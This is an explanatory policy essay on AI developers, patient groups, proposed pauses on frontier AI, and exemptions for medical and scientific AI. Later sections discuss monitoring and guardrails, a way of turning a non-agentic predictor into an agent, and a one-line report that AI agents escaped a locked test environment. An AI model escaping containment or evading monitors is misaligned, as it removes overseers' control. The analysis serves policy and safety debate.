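Every Cure, a charity that looks for new uses for approved drugs, is the closest to a patient group among the named recipients. Its founder, David Fajgenbaum, is a doctor with Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. The charity's software scores about 3,000 drugs against some 18,500 diseases, or roughly 55 million combinations, and the grant is meant to double the number it can evaluate. Since the drugs are already on sale, this work could help people who are ill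 now. If the foundation divided the $9.5 million equally among the six organisations it named, Every Cure would have received about $1.6 million.

CTD Commons is also linked to advocacy through its organiser, Josh Morrison, who is president of 1Day Sooner, a group that speaks for medical trial volunteers. These volunteers are not necessarily patients, and the grant pays for a library of documents, not for campaigning.

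Boston Children's Hospital buys AI from OpenAI, and OpenAI's foundation funds the hospital's rare-disease centre. Becker's Hospital Review reported the hospital's claim that the AI had saved more than $7 million and helped to diagnose over 40 previously unexplained rare conditions. Families who received those diagnoses could speak sincerely about what AI had done for them, but the hospital would be speaking as a customer and grant recipient as well as on behalf of its patients.

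NORD is the only patient group in the table. Its partner, OpenEvidence, makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions and is not a frontier developer. They plan to produce more than 3,000 summaries of rare diseases, which OpenEvidence's system will draft and update monthly. Experts recommended by NORD will help check the versions for doctors, and NORD will help with the versions for families. The summaries could be very useful to someone whose doctor has never seen their disease. The partnership also gives NORD an interest in the survival of one company's product. A pause on frontier AI development would not remove existing summaries, though it might delay improvements if OpenEvidence depended on new models from other companies.

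### Anthropic as a drug developer

Anthropic has begun to develop its own medicines. In July 2026 it bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee, Cody Tranbarger, who used Anthropic's Claude models to coordinate consultants and 11 outside laboratories. Mithril was working on two rare muscular dystrophies, mainly LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, which weakens the connections between muscle fibres and the tissue around them. The proposed drug is an antibody that would link the fibres to that tissue. NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic* reports that a candidate could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest.

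The evidence so far comes from mice. According to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026), seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers did not assign the mice at random, and they tested the treated mice four to five months after the untreated ones. The colony was moved in between. Claude also made mistakes, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. A useful drug is still possible, but families should not expect one yet.

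Other deals suggest that AI companies' interest in medicine is commercial as well as charitable. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* reports a purchase that neither company had confirmed at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic will work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and that it expects the experience to improve its products for the rest of the industry. OpenAI has agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, which sells AI agents that track the timetables of drug programmes, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026).

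An AI company that owns a drug has the same reasons as a drug company to seek patients' support. If Mithril's antibody reaches human trials, Anthropic will need families affected by LAMA2 dystrophy to enrol and may want them to testify before the FDA. Those families would depend on Anthropic for the drug, which might make them reluctant to criticise the company about anything else.

Anthropic's share offering in the autumn of 2026 could add much more money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, commits the company to balancing shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the document says that AI could help cure diseases such as cancer and could also lead to new biological weapons. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic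 promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported experts' view that the company keeps wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Before the sale, reporters expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, which would make 5 per cent worth $100 billion. One per cent of that, $1 billion, would be enough to give more than 3,000 patient groups $300,000 each. A $300,000 grant would roughly double the annual revenue of a typical group in Rose's 2017 survey of drug-industry funding.

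Anthropic has not promised any of this money to patients. It says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic's own biomedical research will stay inside the company. Its announcement does not restrict the fund to medicine, biosecurity and global health, although tdefender, a newsletter hostile to vaccines, claimed that the fund was dedicated to those areas. The newsletter also describes a four-year, $200 million health partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation and, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic would mostly contribute staff time and credits for using its AI. Neither the fund nor the partnership names a patient group as a beneficiary.

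The fund is not allowed to use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, which would stop it from paying for a campaign directly. But a charity might still be able to accept a grant from the fund for its medical work and then spend more of its other income on politics.

### Patients in the arguments against AI rules

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, funds a campaign called AI for America, which promotes the benefits of AI through advertising, coalitions and social media. Its website describes an unnamed patient with Castleman disease who was about to enter hospice care. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used machine learning to search 4,000 existing medicines and found one that nobody had tried for the disease. The patient has been in remission for almost two years.

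Fajgenbaum led that research, so his work connects TechNet's story with OpenAI's grant to Every Cure. There is no evidence that the two organisations coordinated, and a striking recovery is an obvious choice for both. The story is good evidence that AI can find new uses for old drugs, but one recovery cannot show how often such searches succeed. Like the hospital tools in Newton's article against a slowdown, it is weak evidence against a frontier pause, because the researchers used a specialised system.

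Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes a better-funded campaign. Build American AI is a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that had announced $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements for federal AI rules in place of state ones. It does not have to name its donors, unlike Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The organisers promised to highlight AI's opportunities for "workers and communities" and did not mention patients. The campaign is therefore evidence that the industry lobbies heavily, but not that it uses patients to do so.

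OpenAI published a set of policy proposals called *Keeping Patients First* in spring 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company asked for patients to have more access to their medical data, for clinicians to use AI more widely, and for regulators to update their rules for AI-supported care. It also said that clinicians should remain responsible for medical decisions, which is close to what the National Health Council wants. OpenAI sells AI to hospitals and encourages patients to connect their records to ChatGPT, so it would profit from all three changes, though patients might benefit too. The proposals concern the use of AI in medicine, and a government could adopt all of them while also limiting the development of frontier AI.

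In May 2026, Ross Marchand cited patients' interests to oppose a broader kind of regulation. Marchand runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that favours smaller government, and was responding to reports that Trump might require government approval before companies released new AI models. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), he argued that such a system would repeat the FDA's failures. He said officials who feared blame would act "on the hunch" that AI services might cause harm later and block ones that could save patients' lives. The article does not disclose who funds the alliance.

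Marchand is right that officials fear blame, as Bate also found at the FDA, but his evidence is less convincing. He says the number of experimental drugs in testing rose from about 11,000 a year before the covid pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022, while the number of new drugs approved stayed roughly flat. But a drug that entered trials in 2022 would often still be in them in 2025, so approvals could not yet have caught up even if the FDA had caused no delays.

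He also cites the outcry from patient groups over the FDA's rejections of rare-disease drugs. Those groups asked the agency to judge particular drugs more flexibly. Many patient organisations, including NORD, opposed the right-to-try bill in 2018 because it removed the FDA's review, so their anger at individual decisions does not imply that they reject approval systems in general. Neither Marchand nor Newton quotes any patient group on AI.

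### How far enlistment has gone

An AI developer could enlist patient groups gradually. They might start with a shared interest, and the developer might then fund the groups, use patients' stories in its own campaigns, and eventually lobby alongside them. The steps could also come in a different order. For example, a trade association can use a patient's story without contacting any patient group.

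The shared interest is well documented and does not depend on developers' money. Two charities, the BrightFocus Foundation and Alzheimer's Los Angeles, are jointly paying for two pilot studies that apply AI to Alzheimer's. The Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative, a research body, doubled a $1 million prize competition for agentic AI that could speed up Alzheimer's research, and said some of the resulting tools would appear at the Alzheimer's Association's 2026 conference. People who have paid for such tools would have their own reasons to object to a pause that restricted the tools.

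AI companies have funded universities, hospitals and charities that serve patients, but no frontier developer is known to have given a grant to a patient group that campaigns on AI rules. A few uses of patients' stories in the dispute are also documented. TechNet's page contains one such story, and Marchand used patient groups' complaints without claiming their support.

No patient group is known to have lobbied with an AI developer against limits on frontier AI. The nearest documented case is the National Health Council working group that wrote the council's principles for AI in health in 2024. Its members included Amazon, the consultancy Deloitte, two drug companies and the ALS Association. A Google speaker has addressed another of the council's AI forums, and the council tells technology companies that its work offers "early insight into where regulation is headed".

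Companies that help write a patient group's principles may influence what it later tells Congress. However, the council's requests do not seem to simply reflect what industry wants. It wants human oversight, openness about changes to AI models, and limits on insurers' algorithms, even though its members include groups that represent insurers. Its record gives some reason to think it can disagree with companies it works with, but its ability to do so over frontier AI is untested.

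No joint lobbying had emerged by December 2026, but this is only mildly reassuring because a campaign can form quickly. Even the Score, the campaign for flibanserin, began about six months after Sprout appealed against the FDA's rejection of the drug. The open letter from employees of the AI companies was less than five months old at the start of December, and Congress had not passed any limit on frontier development for patient groups to oppose.

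### Developers who want to slow down

Amodei, Altman and Brockman all called for limits in the autumn of 2026, although talk of enlisting patient groups against a pause assumes that developers oppose one. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* pointed out that chief executives made these calls while their companies released new models. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, whose offshoot campaigns against state regulation. He could want federal limits but no state ones without contradicting himself, but patient groups should not assume that a company and the political funds its leaders support will ask for the same thing.

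The offering document raised similar doubts about Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the document that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He was too pessimistic, since a month later Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. A short delay, however, costs far less than a long one. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test of the company's public mission would come when keeping to it was expensive.

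A developer that wants an industry-wide slowdown has a reason to seek patients' consent, since opposition from people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease would make legislation harder to pass. It might promise to continue its medical work, or point to the grants it has made. Companies on both sides of the dispute, all with medical products to sell, would then be lobbying patient groups. These groups could support both limits on frontier models and wider use of AI in medicine without contradiction, provided the limits did not apply to the systems their researchers use.

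## Whether patient groups would accept an exemption for scientific AI

Limits on frontier AI would spare the systems medical researchers use only if lawmakers drew the boundary carefully. No patient group appears to have said where it should lie, so how the groups would respond can only be inferred, mostly from how they have behaved in disputes over drugs.

### What lawmakers could exempt

The narrowest exemption would cover clinical tools that regulators have already authorised, most of which do a single job. Queen of Hearts, which the FDA authorised in September 2026, reads the heart's electrical signals to look for heart attacks that the usual criteria miss, according to Townhall, a conservative American website.

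A wider exemption would add specialised models, which scientists train on one kind of biological data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best known. Google's AlphaGenome predicts how a change in DNA may affect the activity of genes. There are about 9 billion possible mutations, far too many to test in a laboratory. Tran's *From Data to Discovery* describes X-Cell, which learned from almost 26 million cells whose genes scientists had disturbed. It predicts how a cell will respond to such a disturbance. None of these models can hack a company or plan a campaign of any kind.

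The widest exemption would also allow a general system that could reason about any subject, provided it was not an agent. The leading proposal for such a system is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's models, set it out with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that medicine and science can have most of AI's benefits without agents.

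### How Scientist AI would work

A user would ask Scientist AI a question, such as whether a drug will slow a disease, and get back a probability and the reasoning behind it. One part of the system would generate rival explanations of the evidence, and another would weigh them. Suppose it considers one theory of the disease 70 per cent likely and a rival theory 30 per cent likely. If the drug has a 10 per cent chance of working under the first theory and a 60 per cent chance under the second, the answer is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 per cent. Developers would train the system only to make such estimates accurate, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. They hope that it would therefore have no reason to distort an answer to influence events. It would keep no memory between questions, and it would treat a sentence in a journal as evidence that somebody had made a claim, not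 as a fact. Today's chatbots, by contrast, learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like, and Bengio thinks both steps can give them goals that nobody chose.

Nobody had built this system by late 2026, but LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, had produced a mathematical argument that it would be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if the paper's assumptions hold. One assumption is that somebody can sort the training text into facts and claims. The paper gives requirements for this sorting but no finished method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other companies'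 AI systems and block dangerous actions. LawZero expects Scientist AI to help medical researchers later.

### What pause proposals say about medicine

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public supported building it. The one-sentence statement does not mention medicine, but in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) writes that leading figures want "controllable AI tools" for health and other fields. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, said that developers should "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases".

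A patient group could reasonably ask for any law to include this promise. The ban as written would not cover clinical tools or specialised models, since none of them is close to superintelligence, but it might well cover Scientist AI. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, whether or not it has goals, and a Scientist AI that worked as its designers hope could meet that definition. Bengio signed the statement, so he presumably accepts that his own system would have to wait until other scientists judged it safe.

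The central request of the employees' letter of July 2026, which concerns AI that builds better AI, also has no medical exemption. But Reece (2026) quotes the signatories' view that society may need "the option to buy time" to realise AI's potential.

None of the three steps in Amodei's September 2026 essay exempts medicine. But his later proposal would only stop companies briefly from using their newest models to train new ones, so hospitals and laboratories could still use those models. Bengio wants a stricter stop that would affect medicine similarly. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he complained that most computing power goes into training future systems instead of using the present ones for society's benefit.

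These proposals protect medicine mainly because their restrictions target something else. That protection is adequate if the final law is as narrow as its supporters intend, but patient groups have no assurance that it will be.

Critics of a slowdown, including Newton, have asked for a firmer boundary between clinical tools and potentially dangerous models. Townhall complained in September that the debate treats an algorithm that finds lung nodules as the same technology as a model that might mount a cyberattack. The critics and most pause campaigners therefore agree that clinical tools should be treated separately.

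One of Townhall's examples of useful medical AI is an OpenAI case study in which general-purpose frontier models helped in the search for antibiotics. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had argued that caution about language models need not delay medicine as long as the medical advances come from different systems. That condition fails if scientists increasingly use frontier models to find drugs, and an exemption for specialised models would then protect only part of the research.

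### Four questions for a patient group

Before accepting an exemption, a patient group could ask whether it lets the research its members are waiting for continue, whether it applies from the first day of a pause, whether it comes with funding and computing power, and who decides doubtful cases. The answers depend on which AI systems the exemption covers.

| Question | Approved clinical tools | Specialised models | Scientist AI |
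|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep the awaited research? | Hardly any; it protects present care | Much of it, especially in genetics and drug design | Perhaps most, if the system works |
| Does it apply from the first day? | Yes | Yes for existing models; new ones might need a ruling | No; there is nothing to exempt yet |
| Does it come with money and computing power? | Sales usually pay | Needs public data and grants | Needs funding on the scale of a frontier company |
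| Who decides doubtful cases? | The FDA could decide most | No obvious body | Somebody would have to judge whether it is an agent |

### Whether the awaited research would continue

An exemption for approved clinical tools would matter to a woman with a tumour that an AI-assisted radiologist might find, but people with ALS need a drug that does not exist, so it would do almost nothing for them.

Specialised models would preserve much more. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that AI already helps design molecules and predict which will be toxic, and that small companies and universities are building these tools, not the large AI developers. Her view has some support from the drug industry. Marcus quotes David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, who said that language models are not particularly good at biology or chemistry because they learned human language instead.

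Scientist AI could in principle also choose experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90 per cent chance of a positive result if one theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if the other is. Whatever the result, scientists will end up 90 per cent sure of one theory. If the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, they would end up only 60 per cent sure. By the usual mathematical measure, the first experiment yields about 18 times as much information. Bengio and his co-authors would train the system to propose highly informative experiments, which people would then carry out or simulate.

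Leaving the work to people could be a serious drawback. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems, connected to automated laboratories, that form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, study the result and start again. Rowstron and Chadha, who work for ARIA, a British agency that funds research, think these systems could greatly speed up discovery. A system that does all this with little supervision is an agent, so an exemption for non-agentic AI would not cover it.

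How much patients would lose depends on how long the experiments take. If cells need three weeks to grow and a scientist takes a day to approve the next step, each round lasts 22 days instead of 21, a delay of about 5 per cent. If a chemical test takes two hours, an automated laboratory could run 12 rounds a day without waiting for approval, but only one if a scientist approves the next test each morning. Scientists could recover some of the lost time by approving tests in batches. The loss would be largest in early chemistry and close to zero in a clinical trial that follows patients for five years.

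### Whether the exemption would apply from the first day

Governments have already restricted frontier models without exempting medical research. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. A laboratory that relied on either model had to wait or use something else.

Regulatory relief can come too late, as it did in Europe for OpenEvidence's AI system for doctors. The system counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, and the company said it could not realistically meet the resulting duties. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* reports that European doctors lost access in April 2026, four months before the duties were due to begin. In May, negotiators agreed to postpone some of those duties until December 2027.

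A pause law could delay even exempt systems if each one needed its own approval. If an agency took nine months to clear a new protein model, that model would in effect be paused for nine months. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting whole classes of system in the law itself, which would be easy for authorised devices and fairly easy for models that handle only proteins or DNA.

A pause could also include an exemption for Scientist AI from the first day, but patients would gain nothing until somebody built it. A patient group that accepted this exemption in place of access to today's frontier models would be giving up existing tools for one that might not work.

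### Whether money and computing power would come with it

Permission to do research is of little use to scientists who cannot fund their work. Right-to-try laws had a similar weakness, since they let patients try unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission but did not require companies to supply them.

Hospital purchases mostly fund clinical tools, while specialised models depend more on public money. Javorsky says venture investment in new biotechnology is at a ten-year low, and she wants governments to pay for more data collections like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. An exemption would allow scientists to train models on such data, but someone would still have to collect it.

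Scientist AI would need by far the most computing power. LawZero started with about $40 million from donors, less than a thirteen-thousandth of what companies planned to spend on superintelligence in 2026. Bengio said at the launch that he wanted to prove the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He thinks the system must be at least as capable as the agents it monitors. A law capping the computing power used to train any model would therefore stop Scientist AI too, unless lawmakers exempted it.

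A pause might leave some of the companies' computers idle, but the companies would still own them. A patient group could ask for a levy on the companies' spending, though no pause proposal from the institute, the employees or Amodei is known to include one. One per cent of the companies' planned spending would be $5.4 billion, three-quarters of the National Cancer Institute's annual budget, but the levy would raise less than that because companies would spend less during a pause.

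### Who would decide doubtful cases

Some systems are hard to classify. Bo Wang, the University of Toronto computer scientist who led the work on X-Cell, also helped build BioReason, which joins a specialised DNA model to a language model that can reason. A later version predicts what proteins do, and Wang says its predictions were better than human experts' about 80 per cent of the time. An official could classify BioReason as specialised because of its purpose or as general because it contains a language model. Its makers would need to know which classification applied if they wanted to replace the language model with a stronger one.

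Whether a system is an agent is also a matter of degree, which Bengio and his co-authors judge by how intelligent the system is, how much it can do in the world and how strongly it pursues goals. An official would have to decide how much of each to allow.

The FDA understands medical devices but has little experience with AI that escapes its developers' control. A new AI safety agency would understand that risk but have little experience with medical devices. Its officials would also fear blame, which Bate saw as a reason for caution at the FDA.

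A patient group could ask for a seat on the body that decides on exemptions, published reasons for each decision, and a deadline for making it. There is a precedent for the deadline in the FDA's 30-day limit for objecting to a new clinical trial. A similar limit would suit a model that reads scans, but it would be reckless for one that could design a virus, because the harm might be impossible to undo.

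Uncertainty would do harm even if the eventual decisions were good. ICT&health reports that many European health providers have put off using AI that writes up doctors' notes, although the law might well treat it as low-risk. They would rather wait than risk misjudging how the law applies.

### Weapons and loopholes

An exemption for narrow or non-agentic AI addresses the danger that a system will pursue goals of its own, but it does not stop a person from misusing the system. Bengio and his co-authors warn that somebody could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, and their 2026 argument for its safety does not cover deliberate misuse. Making a model narrow may not reduce that risk either, because a model that knows only about viral proteins could be more useful to a weapons-maker than a chatbot that knows a little about everything.

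They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm and withholds it if the risk is too high. This would make the same two errors as a drug regulator, allowing some harmful things and blocking some useful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists ask an exempt biology model a million questions a year and would-be weapons-makers ask ten. If the guardrail stops nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the scientists' questions, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate questions and still answers one dangerous question. A stricter guardrail might stop that one too, but it would obstruct more research, as cancer researchers found with Fable 5.

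Checking who is using a model would probably work better than judging each question alone. Governments and developers have begun to do this for other dangers. Fortune reports that OpenAI split access to GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials became concerned about its capabilities. Verified laboratories could similarly get fuller access to a biology model than the public. Patient groups would have reason to support this, though it would favour large institutions over small ones and do nothing about stolen models.

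A broad exemption could also become a loophole. If the law exempted any AI meant for medical research, a company could describe its next frontier model as medical. That description would not be false, since Anthropic is developing drugs and OpenAI's foundation pays for Alzheimer's research. But the same model could also write software, plan cyberattacks and help to build its successor. Lawmakers would do better to define exempt systems by their capabilities, which an outside evaluator can test, than by their developers' intentions.

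Even a test of abilities might miss something, because a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and his co-authors explain that a simple program could do this by repeatedly asking the model what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and then doing it. Their safety argument does not rule this out, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current line of research. An inspector would therefore have to examine everything connected to the model, including the program that acts on its answers. Bengio's paper suggests using a powerful non-agentic system to train models that each know only one field, and giving those to scientists. This would make misuse outside that field harder, but somebody would still have to build and guard the powerful system.

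These objections are much weaker for authorised clinical tools, because a program that finds strokes on scans would not help a terrorist or a rogue agent. An exemption limited to these tools would be the safest, but it would also do the least for patients waiting for a cure.

### Why groups might accept an exemption

The parallel track was an exemption that gave activists access to drugs and left the trials in place. An exemption for specialised models could work similarly in the AI dispute, allowing much of medical research to continue while the most dangerous development slowed down.

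Patient groups have also tended to settle for specific gains, such as the incentives in the Orphan Drug Act or the approval of a particular Duchenne drug. A group whose own research was exempt from a pause would therefore probably have little interest in a long fight over OpenAI's next model.

The comparison is limited because people on the parallel track received a drug within months, while an AI exemption would protect research that might help patients in ten years, or never. Patients would find such an exemption a less satisfying concession, but they would also be less afraid of losing it, so fewer would fight for a better one.

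### Why groups might refuse

Companies have promised patients evidence that came late or not at all, as Roche did with ddC and Sarepta with eteplirsen. A patient group that has been through this might not want to give up working frontier models for Scientist AI. Some specialists are sceptical too. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that the resulting system could go wrong in the same ways as an agent.

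Groups might also conclude that they need the agents. If automated laboratories began to produce good drug candidates, an exemption that excluded agents would look like a ban on the most promising research. Lawmakers could then allow agents that work only inside a sealed laboratory with a fixed set of equipment. That would be a reasonable compromise for many chemical tests, though OpenAI's agents have already escaped one test environment that was supposed to be locked.

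AI developers would have a motive to pay for the argument that no workable line exists between exempt and paused systems. There is no evidence that any has done so through a patient group. Such funding would be hard to recognise because the argument is partly true, as BioReason and OpenEvidence show. A useful check would be to ask people who make the argument to suggest better wording for the exemption. Anyone who rejects every possible wording probably wants no pause at all, since someone trying to protect medical research should be able to name the systems that need protection.

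### Where the groups would probably split

These predictions are inferences. Groups that mainly care about screening and diagnosis would probably accept an exemption for approved clinical tools if makers could keep improving them. Groups for diseases caused by a single faulty gene would want the exemption to include specialised models, and would probably be content with that. The cause of these diseases is known, and models of DNA and proteins address it directly.

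Groups for Alzheimer's disease, ALS and many cancers would be harder to satisfy. Scientists do not fully understand these diseases, so a general system that can compare theories and choose experiments might help more than a better protein model. These groups seem the most likely to demand an exemption for frontier models or automated laboratories, and they include some of the largest charities. But a member with a year to live would gain little from either version of the exemption and might care more about access to treatments already in trials.

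Foundations that pay for research would probably bargain over money and computing power, since they know what a project costs. Volunteer networks have less to bargain with and would be more likely to support or oppose a pause outright. Groups that formed after a product injured their members, such as those of women harmed by Essure, might be the only ones to ask for a narrower exemption. They have seen patients get hurt after a regulator trusted a manufacturer's assurances, so they could also distrust a company that calls its model safe because it is for medicine.
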